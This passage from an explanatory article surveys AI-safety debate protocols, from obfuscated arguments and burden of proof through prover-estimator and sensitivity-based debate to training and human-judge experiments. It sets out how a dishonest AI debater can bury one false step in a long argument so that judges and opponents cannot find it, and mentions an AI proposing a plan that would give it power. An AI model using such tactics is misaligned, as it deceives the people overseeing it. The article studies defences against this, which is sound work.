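The problem also affects counting, which debate handles perfectly when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose they can count exactly over short ranges of numbers but only estimate over long ones, except for one long range whose total they both know. Alice claims eight more than the true total. Each time she splits the range, she divides the remaining excess equally between the two halves, so both counts look plausible and Bob has to guess which to dispute. After ten splits, the average excess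 in the remaining range is 8 ÷ 1,024, or less than a hundredth. If that range is short enough to count exactly, Alice's figure for it is probably correct, in which case Bob loses.

### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, which must all be true for her argument to work. One is false, but neither debater knows which. The judge can check any subclaim reliably but has time for only one, so Bob picks one at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge finds that it is true and Alice wins.

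The judge learns almost nothing from this check. The table assumes the judge initially thinks it is just as likely that exactly one of the 100 subclaims is false as that all of them are true.

| Subclaims checked | Chance of finding the false one | Judge's probability that the argument is flawed if every check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 49.7 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent | 47.4 per cent |
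| 50 | 50 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| 90 | 90 per cent | 9.1 per cent |

Recursion does not improve Bob's chances. Repeatedly halving the list until one subclaim is left takes about seven choices, and since he has to guess each time, he still reaches the false subclaim in only about one debate in 100. With the list of eight numbers, he didn't have to guess, because he could redo the addition and see which half was wrong.

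Raising the penalty for getting caught does not solve the problem either. Suppose Alice gains 1 point when the check succeeds and loses 99 when it fails. Her obfuscated argument then scores zero on average, but so does an honest argument if the judge mistakenly rejects one true subclaim in 100.

### Why the judge cannot tell who is lying

Bob can truthfully say that one of Alice's subclaims is wrong, but he can't show which. If her argument is sound, he can falsely say the same thing. Either way, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it and another who says it probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct, even if the argument is obfuscated.

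Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found these primes, but a quick test shows that the number is not prime. Alice says that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X* except itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could work out the factors. Bob offers the quick test and a proof that it works. As Barnes pointed out to Filan, Alice can reply that the proof contains a mistake but is too long for her to find it.

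They do not think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts against her, while his own failure does not. The problem arises when the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found any flaw. This is often hard to show, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

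Obfuscated arguments are more of a threat because they can look like honest ones. Both can be long, and a single error can ruin either. Barnes and Christiano give two partial examples of honest arguments about physics, which had reached about 30 subclaims with less than half of each argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the final subclaims were never further apart than about 100 and 96 per cent. To side with the honest debater on one of these subclaims, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of a judge. A judge who is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 subclaims should give only a 37 per cent chance that all are true, if the errors are independent.

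An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasons that led its author to a belief, but an honest argument may too. An expert may reach the answer using concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, and then have to build a different and much longer argument for the judge. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that justifies this confidence in steps a layperson could verify.

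One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. But an expert's suspicion may rest only on having solved many similar problems. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler. She said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

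### Who bears the burden of proof

When nobody can find a flaw in an argument, the debate needs a rule for which side loses. Whichever side that is, a debater can win with some kind of lie.

| If nobody locates a flaw | A sound argument meets a dishonest objection | An obfuscated argument meets an honest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The argument wins | Correct verdict | The judge accepts a falsehood |
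| The argument loses | The judge rejects a truth | Correct verdict |

If the objector must prove that an argument is flawed, training will reward debaters for making arguments too complicated to check. If the debater making the argument must prove it sound, an opponent can defeat a long, delicate but sound argument by claiming that it must contain a mistake. Calling a draw prevents both wrong verdicts, but it also lets a dishonest debater avoid losing. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

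The later protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* rejects some sound arguments to avoid accepting false ones, which may seem the safer choice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out that the debater making the case needs only one argument that is not delicate, and that losing with delicate ones gives it a reason to find one. This helps only if such an argument exists and the debater can find it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by an argument that is small or sturdy enough.

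Rejecting a sound argument can also be the more dangerous mistake. In a case that Barnes described to Filan, one AI system recommends a plan and another objects that the plan would give the first system a lot of power. The judge approves the plan if it otherwise looks good and the objector cannot support this accusation. If the accusation is true but the only argument for it is long and delicate, a judge who rejects all such arguments will ignore the warning. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what happens if the judge is wrong, not only on which debater makes the argument.

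The choice matters less for arguments that still hold despite a few errors. If Alice's conclusion is safe unless at least 10 of her 100 subclaims are false, the judge can check 20 at random. When 10 are false, the judge has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, but would need 90 checks for the same chance if only one were false.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use this kind of sturdiness to remove the need for a second debater. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. In one of their settings, a single system reports a computation that relies on many human judgements but whose output stays the same if a small share of them are wrong. A person can then verify the result with a few spot checks, whereas they would have to check every judgement if the output depended on all of them being right.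 Chen and colleagues argue that a result would not mean much anyway if a few human errors could overturn it.

One suggestion for making a task sturdier is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. This protects against careless raters, but it would not make Alice's argument less delicate. If nine people judge each of her 100 subclaims, she can hide the false one by misreporting five of the 900 answers. That is one in 180, so the judge would need about 180 spot checks to have a good chance of finding a misreported answer.

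### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader of Barnes and Christiano's update proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand. Each could then quote an unsupported passage from the other's argument and demand support for it. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, gives this idea a mathematical guarantee. They were thinking of texts such as laws and contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. The follow-up paper *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. A training method for such texts has to cover every phrase without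 making a lawyer read them all.

The protocol works like the running totals in the sum of eight numbers. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one, and the judge checks only that step. The theory assumes that both debaters can predict people's judgements accurately, so Bob can find a flaw by going through every step, which takes about as much work as producing the argument. Alice can no longer just assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X*. She would have to write out a check of every candidate, which is far more than any computer could do.

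If the argument has *T* steps, the honest debater needs computation proportional to at most *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, log *T* is only about 20. The number of human judgements stays fixed as *T* grows. When people use the trained system, nobody judges the debates, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points to a flaw. This is reasonable here because Bob could have found a flaw if there were one.

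Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a separate version of their theorem for noisy judgement. As in their caffeine example, Alice states probabilities and human raters test the one that Bob disputes. The work required depends on a number *K*, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to these probabilities. If none of them changes by more than a small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount.

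An argument that needs 100 separate yes answers is very sensitive to small changes in the chance of each one. If each has a 99 per cent chance, all 100 come out as yes 37 per cent of the time. If each has a 98 per cent chance, this falls to 13 per cent. *K* can be as high as 100 for such an argument. Because human judgement is noisy, the number of judgements needed grows with *K*², so the argument may need 10,000 times as many as one with a *K* of 1, even when Alice writes out every step. In general, the protocol saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

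With noisy judgement, an honest Alice is guaranteed to win at least three fifths of the time if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, she is guaranteed to win at most two fifths of the time against an honest Bob. Repeating the debate widens this gap, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98 per cent of the time. However, the fixed number of human judgements can be huge. When *K* is 1, the published protocol requires Alice's probability to be within 1/600 of the raters' average and needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

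### What recursion would have saved

The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate illustrates this with an AI system that submits a large change to a program. With recursion, the debate could narrow to which version of a software library is in use, which a person can look up. Without recursion, the system has to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

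Debaters may be unable to break some knowledge down into claims they can check. For example, an AI system may trust a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout training. Barnes told Filan that a debater could in principle claim that the rule worked on each half of the training data and let the opponent choose a half to dispute. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule did on each example. Writing out the evidence could require as many steps as there are examples, even though applying the rule takes a moment.

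*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers bringing back some recursion. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation would take a million steps. If Alice writes out only her own 1,000 steps and then explains the one that Bob disputes, she writes 2,000. But if Alice has guessed the answers to steps that neither debater can solve, Bob may know that one is wrong without knowing which. He would then need an explanation of all 1,000 steps, which again takes a million.

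The follow-up proposes that Bob test whether Alice can solve such steps. If she claims to know that a large number has no factors in certain ranges, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of her the same question about the product. If the copy says there are no factors, he reveals the factors and wins. This works only if Bob can create questions whose answers he knows and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, even one such question is hard to create.

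A reader objected that the copy could just say it didn't know. The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the two questions were known to be similarly hard, and that the researchers had no useful way to make this precise. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented doubly-efficient debate at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, their slides still listed obfuscated arguments under future work.

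## Deciding by probabilities and by tests of sensitivity

Obfuscated arguments work because an honest debater who cannot locate the flaw has nothing to show the judge. Two later protocols require less of that debater. In prover-estimator debate (2025), the debater only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. In a protocol from October 2026, the debater works out how heavily the conclusion depends on each subclaim and then picks one at random. In both, a debater with a true answer needs a stable argument for it, meaning that small errors in the subclaims do not change the conclusion.

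### A probability for every subclaim

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the earlier protocol in plain terms. Alice, the prover, states an answer. Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right. Every round then has the same four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on whether the subclaims before it are true.
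3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides directly whether the last subclaim is true.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. She starts with a small score, which is larger if Bob thinks her answer likely. After that she earns points by predicting his errors. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60 per cent and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70 per cent, he has contradicted himself in the direction she predicted, and she gains 0.10 times the weight of that round. If they imply 50 per cent, she loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the implied probability, so she gains 0.40 if the claim is true and loses 0.60 if it is false. Later rounds carry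 more weight.

The obfuscated argument has 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of zero, so Alice's opening payment is zero. He then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives every subclaim a probability of 99 per cent and still implies zero for the conclusion, so he has not contradicted himself. He can say this only because his probabilities are allowed to depend on one another. If he treated the subclaims as independent, they would imply a probability of 37 per cent for the conclusion instead of zero, and Alice could profit from the mismatch.

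Alice has to pick a subclaim and say whether the 99 per cent probability given for it is too low or too high. If she says too low, she gains 0.01 each of the 99 times out of 100 that the judge finds the subclaim true, and loses 0.99 the one time it is false, so her average gain is zero. If she says too high, the gains and losses are swapped and the average is still zero. Under simple recursion, the same argument would have won 99 debates out of 100.

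She could profit if she knew where the flaw was and Bob did not. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as when they are the same model. He expected that a stronger or very different model, acting as prover, could build arguments that the estimator could not handle.

### What an honest prover can count on

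The designers had to prove that the protocol was complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest Alice with a true answer can secure some minimum payoff whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if Alice's answers are false, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff from them close to zero without needing vastly more computation than she does.

To check completeness, suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on three studies, any two of which would be enough. All three are sound, but Bob gives the claim only a 20 per cent chance of being true. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then admits that the studies are sound, his probabilities imply that the claim is nearly 100 per cent likely, and Alice gains about 0.80. To stay consistent, he has to pretend there is an 80 per cent chance that at least two studies are unsound. Even if he divides the understatement equally among the three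 studies, he has to understate each one's probability by 53 percentage points. Alice picks one, says that his probability for it is too low, and gains when the judge finds the study sound.

Bob can also try to make Alice lose points in the current round. If his probabilities for the studies imply only 5 per cent for the claim, Alice has called the direction wrongly and loses 0.15. But he must then understate at least one study by 63 percentage points rather than 53. The weights grow so that her extra gain in the next round covers the loss, which it does if that round counts at least one and a half times as much.

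If Alice instead has a true claim that depends on all of 100 subclaims, Bob can hide the same lie much better by spreading the 80 points evenly and giving each subclaim 99.2 per cent. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she can expose an error of only less than one point. The next round would have to count 100 times as much to make up for such a small error.

Soundness is harder to prove because Bob may be unable to work out which subclaims are true. But he only needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth, meaning that no bet she can make against them wins on average. The proof starts with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice has a profitable bet against him, his probabilities change to remove it, and after a limited number of corrections no profitable bet is left. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows only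 that a modest Bob exists, and training still has to find him. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the example's 100 subclaims are far more than the theorem can handle in one step.

Bob's strategy in this proof depends on Alice's, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice, the leader, commits to a strategy chosen in anticipation of Bob's best reply. If her arguments are stable and she can answer every subclaim that comes up in them, she answers all but a small share of questions correctly at any such equilibrium. To reach one, a developer should update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from a Bob who has adapted to her.

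The stability assumption matters only for completeness. Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is required for usefulness but not for safety. If a true answer has no stable argument, an honest Alice may fail to earn her minimum payoff, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing. Developers could notice the problem because the honest Alice's average payoff would fall below a known threshold.

### The corrected definition of stability

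In the 2025 version, an argument was stable if, whenever no estimate was off by more than some small amount, the conclusion had to be off by less than that amount. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of an argument where Bob should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent probability if he believes each subclaim with 90 per cent. The three studies fit this description if they fail independently, because when each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, at least two hold 97.2 per cent of the time.

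But Bob can say that the studies always fail in pairs rather than independently, with a 5 per cent chance for each of the three possible pairs. Every study still has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, yet the claim fails 15 per cent of the time, so an error of ten points has grown to fifteen. The original definition did not cover this case because it limited the error in each conditional probability, the chance that a study is sound given how the earlier ones turned out. In Bob's account, each study looks good on its own and becomes doubtful only once another has failed.

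The designers corrected the definition in July 2026. It now limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability and lets the errors coincide in the most damaging way. An argument is stable with factor ρ if errors of size ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. For the three studies ρ is 1.5, and for the argument that needs all 100 subclaims it is 100. The factor cannot be less than 1, because Bob can always have everything the conclusion depends on fail together.

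This changed which arguments qualify. Beth Barnes had commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the original condition was strong. It excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. Under the corrected definition, an argument that needs all four of its subclaims has a ρ of 4, and a developer may choose to allow it. But the payoff that an honest Alice can be sure of shrinks by a factor of ρ in every round. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, it is 1/256 of the final round's maximum payoff.

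### Sixty-six papers out of ninety-nine

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random to debate next, so he no longer estimates anything.

Their example is a research agent that has made a statistical assumption. Suppose the judge would accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject, meaning at least 50, were correct and supported it. Each subclaim concerns one paper, and Alice marks it true to claim that the paper is correct and supports the assumption.

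Suppose Alice marks 66 papers as true. If the assumption fails the test, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 marks are false. Without reading the papers, Bob can draw one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about a quarter, of picking a false one. If Alice had marked only 50 as true, a single false mark could change the result, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1/50.

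| Papers Alice marks as true | Fewest false marks if her claim is false | Chance that one draw finds a false mark | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51 per cent | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39 per cent | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26 per cent | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11 per cent | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2 per cent | 50 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs to compute something. In this table it is one divided by the chance in the previous column. The general definition uses sensitive blocks, which are sets of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion. With 66 papers marked true, any 17 of those marks form a sensitive block. A liar who falsifies one sensitive block at random can set the probability of choosing each block so that no single answer is falsified with a probability above some limit. If the lowest achievable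 limit is 1/ρ, the sensitivity is ρ.

Bob's side of the same problem gives him his sampling rule. He assigns a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 to each answer so that every sensitive block *B* has a total weight of at least one, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ over the answers in *B* is at least 1 for every sensitive block *B*

He then draws each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least one and the total weight is ρ, so he draws an answer from any given sensitive block with a probability of at least 1/ρ. For the papers, the weight is 1/17 on each of the 66 and zero on the rest, for a total of 66/17.

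The weights become more useful when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose the assumption also requires the agent to have loaded the right data file. If Alice's conclusion is false, either her claim about the file is false or at least 17 of her marks are. Bob gives the file a weight of 1 and each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17, so the sensitivity is 83/17, or about 4.9. He checks the file with probability 17/83 and each paper with probability 1/83. In either case, he has at least a one-in-five chance of checking a false subclaim. If he had chosen among the 67 subclaims with equal probability, he would have checked the file only once in 67 debates on average. Chen and colleagues' condition for their spot checks, which need no second debater, corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

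### Many runs of one debate

A full debate repeats this step. The debaters agree in advance on a limit for the sensitivity and on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice states her answer, splits the question into subclaims and marks each one as true or false. She loses if her marks don't yield her answer under the rule or if the sensitivity is above the limit. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim, and Alice has to defend her mark for it in the same way. After a set number of levels, the judge examines the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her mark.

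With a limit of 4, if Alice's opening answer is false, each draw has at least a one-in-four chance of landing on another false mark. In a debate three levels deep, the judge therefore reaches a false mark at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, of the time. Alice may win the other 63 out of 64 debates with a false answer, so a single win is almost no evidence that she is right.

The evidence comes from repetition. Bob makes fresh draws each time, and his chance of catching a lie is always at least 1/64, whatever Alice does. The table shows the probability that a false answer survives. It also shows what a judge who began with even odds should believe about a surviving answer, assuming honest answers always survive.

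| Debates | Greatest chance that a false answer survives them all | Judge's probability that the answer is false if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4 per cent | 49.6 per cent |
| 64 | 36.5 per cent | 26.7 per cent |
| 191 | 4.9 per cent | 4.7 per cent |
| 300 | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |

So 191 debates are enough to catch a lie with 95 per cent probability. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, the complete argument has 99³, or 970,299, subclaims at the bottom level, and the judge looks at no more than 191 of them.

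A higher limit requires many more debates. At a depth of three, a limit of 10 would require about 3,000 debates for the same confidence, while a limit of 50, which would admit the bare majority of 50 papers, would require about 374,000. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents this as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them.

These figures hold only if the judge never misjudges the last subclaim. If the judge makes random mistakes one time in 100, an honest Alice has only about a 15 per cent chance of getting through 191 debates without a loss, so one loss no longer proves a lie. She will lose about two debates on average, and a liar about five. A developer could still tell them apart by counting losses, but only with many more debates. The judge's mistakes matter less in training, where honesty only has to lose less often than lying.

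### Stronger guarantees, and a limit on them

Honesty is a dominant strategy in the newer protocol, meaning it is a debater's best policy whatever the other debater does. If Alice's answer is true and she has an argument within the limit, she wins every debate by marking each subclaim correctly. If her answer is false, Bob can use his sampling rule to catch her with at least the stated probability, however she arranges her lies. He only has to understand how her conclusion depends on the subclaims, without studying her habits or finding out which subclaims are false. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob needs a strategy fitted to Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable in practice.

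The guarantee also applies to each question separately. The theorem for prover-estimator debate is about an average over the training questions, so Alice might answer almost all of them honestly and still do better by lying on a few. The newer theorem covers the worst case and rules out such questions, provided the true answer has an argument within the limit and Alice can answer every subclaim in it.

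The researchers then proved that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions. They treat human judgement as a black box, so that the only way to learn how a person would rule on a question is to ask it. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the argument is *d* levels deep, and the questions at the bottom are all different. To be right with a probability of 1 − ε, the opponent and the judge together must ask at least

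(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

of those questions. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95 per cent reliability, this comes to 58, compared with the protocol's 191.

The proof considers a checker examining a true argument. If the checker asks *m* questions in all, adding up how often it looks at each question at the bottom shows that it visits some sensitive block with probability at most *m*/ρᵈ. Reversing the answers in that block makes the conclusion false, but the checker sees no difference unless it looks inside the block. This holds even if the checker can read the whole argument and has an honest opponent to help it.

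The bound counts the opponent's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human's part to a single ruling, but the opponent must first go through all 970,299 subclaims of the argument in this example.

A protocol might escape the bound by using information about human judgement other than its answers. A famous theorem about interactive proofs, in which one untrusted prover convinces a checker of a mathematical fact, uses such information for ordinary computation, where the checker can read the program, but nobody can read the program behind a person's judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that proofs with a single prover face a similar barrier. If a result depends on many black-box answers all being right, the checker has to verify each one. They avoid this barrier when the black box has a special algebraic form, for instance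 when it represents a database that can be rewritten as a simple polynomial, but they don't claim that human judgement has this form. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions another possibility, a protocol that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but does not say how it would work.

### True answers that lose

Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers are correct and support the assumption. Alice's claim is then true by the agreed standard, and she can mark every paper correctly. But she still loses, because Bob points out that reversing any one of her 50 marks would reverse the conclusion, which puts her argument's sensitivity far above the limit. His objection is a conclusive refutation, since anyone can check it by counting, but it refutes only her argument. The verdict therefore leaves open whether the assumption is justified.

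*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this as a natural restriction when every step depends on fuzzy human judgement, much as Chen and colleagues defend their own restriction. The defence is weaker for reasoning whose steps people can check almost perfectly. Mathematicians, for example, rely on proofs even though a single wrong step invalidates a proof.

Splitting a delicate argument into small groups makes a flaw in it no easier to find. In the trick with the coin under the cup, Alice built up 128 claims, one of them false, by dividing a claim in two seven times. Each division needs both halves to be true, so its sensitivity is 2, well within a limit of 4. But Bob's chance of following the false claim halves at each division, so he reaches it in one debate out of 128, no more often than by guessing. An argument whose every step is essential can pass the limit this way, but the protocol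 is then no better than guessing at finding the flaw. With groups of four, a proof of about a million steps takes ten rounds, and it would take about three million debates to catch a flaw in it with 95 per cent probability.

The debaters also can't challenge the rule that combines the subclaims. Both accept it before they start, and a judge must be able to see easily that it is valid for the question at hand. Bob can dispute how Alice marked the papers or how close the vote is, but he can't argue that counting papers is a poor method because, say, journals rarely publish negative results. A debater could undercut the argument this way in a protocol built on defeaters, but neither of these protocols gives Bob a turn to offer a counterargument.

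### Whether real questions have stable arguments

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their work does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, but they offer a sufficient condition. If every judgement at the bottom of an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, one can replace that judgement with a majority vote over the evidence. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Using it here requires somebody to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell.

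The method also suits the original definition of stability better than the corrected one. Voting removes errors that occur separately, but a liar can still corrupt the few votes that decide one essential subclaim. The corrected definition allows for that kind of concentrated error. Sensitivity is lower when the conclusion would hold without some of its support, as when 66 papers agree and 50 would have been enough.

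Barnes doubted that the 2025 protocol should change anybody's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it solved the examples in which her team had first found the problem. Her concern had always been the honest arguments that such a protocol rejects along with the obfuscated ones. She thought it easy to find things a model might know without having a compact, stable argument for them, citing Christiano's example of a system that has learned to translate without seeing translated texts. She allowed that such cases might be rare, and that the debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

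The other hope she saw was a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the dispute over whether a large number is prime, familiar concepts let both sides see at once whether a lemma behind the quick test is right, but nothing similar helps them with claims about factors. Sensitivity does not distinguish the two arguments, because both may be equally delicate even though only the one about factors can contain a flaw that the debaters would miss.

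Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, replied with a proposal for measuring how often stable arguments exist. In his proposed task, the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge cannot see, and debate whether it uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook would be likely to choose. Pfau picked this task because it resembles advice about research, where much depends on taste. He could not say what independent evidence would look like there. Irving thought that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

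### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate from beginning to end. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator were copies of the same Llama model, first with one billion parameters and later with three and eight billion. Instead of a human judge, larger commercial models ruled on the last subclaim several times, and the majority decided.

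Training ran for up to 100 rounds of updates in the main experiment. The estimator learned after every round from the difference between its probabilities and the larger models' rulings. The prover learned by reinforcement learning after every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to it first.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the untrained model. In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, the next had little to do with the first, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 50 per cent, although it had access to the passage. The larger models did no better, and the largest needed four days for 120 rounds of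 training.

Guan and Hou describe a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through small adjustments. They add that the results do not refute the protocol, and their list of limitations supports this caution. The models were very small, the debates were shallow, and nobody planted hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test resistance to obfuscation. The estimator's training also differed from the theory. It learned from rulings on the subclaims, whereas the protocol rewards it only when the prover fails to predict its errors. The experiment does show that the theorem's starting conditions are demanding. A prover that cannot split a claim into relevant parts has no stable argument to offer, and an estimator that cannot judge a statement about a text it has just read cannot produce probabilities close to the truth.

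Guan and Hou suggest dealing with these problems one at a time. A developer would first make sure that the rulings on final subclaims are consistent, then collect sensible decompositions, then train the estimator on those alone, and only then let the two models compete. The newer protocol would make training the estimator unnecessary, since Bob's draws follow from a calculation and he has no probabilities to learn. Alice would still have to learn to split claims well. So far, only proofs support the newer protocol.

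## Whether people correct their judgements after a debate

The protocols for stable arguments end with a judge ruling on one small claim. In the main experiments with human judges since 2022, people have instead read a short exchange about a whole question and said which side is right. Nothing forces the debaters to narrow the dispute to a point the judge can check. These experiments measure whether people revise their opinions for the better after inconclusive arguments, not whether they accept conclusive refutations.

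Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues ran one such experiment with 507 participants for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each, about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights and later decided they were not viable.

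Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether humans have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, each of which had to defend one statement. The debaters wrote at the same time, in three rounds of at most 100 words per turn. Afterwards the participants chose again and rated their confidence again.

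In the debate about supersonic flight, one side points out that the airliner Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, so a participant who has never heard of Concorde can only judge which story seems more plausible. The debaters also had to keep to the matching general claim, so the dishonest one had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed at all. This may have made some lies easier to notice than a lie about American policy alone would have been.

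### Mistakes corrected and mistakes caused

The table compares debate with consultancy, in which Claude Opus 4.5 defended either the true statement or the false one.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3 per cent) | 41 (51.25 per cent) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6 per cent) | 39 (48.75 per cent) |
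| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The gain after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). If debate had no effect, chance would produce a gain that large only about 3 per cent of the time. The small fall after consultancy was not significant.

Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it about as often after consultancy (41 per cent) as after debate (35 per cent). The protocols differed mainly in their effect on judges who began with the right answer: 44 per cent abandoned it after consultancy, compared with only 11 per cent after debate. An opponent seems to have helped mostly by protecting judges from false arguments that would otherwise have gone unanswered.

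Consultancy also raised confidence by 16 points without improving average accuracy. After a debate, confidence rose by 10 points, and accuracy rose too.

The comparison between the two protocols is weaker than the before-and-after comparison. The two groups of judges started ten points apart and finished nine points apart in the other direction, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce the final gap. Their tasks also differed, since judges in the consultancy condition asked questions while those in the debate condition only read. Even after a debate, 35 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer still held it.

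Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction would carry over to related claims. They had another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then asked them about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.56 per cent answered the first question correctly. Afterwards, 58.43 per cent answered the second correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction).

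The researchers nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over to related statements, because accuracy was almost the same whether they asked about the debated statement or a related one. But the true difference could plausibly be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the experiment is too small to show that the two results are equal or to settle whether corrections spread.

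### Judges who already hold a view

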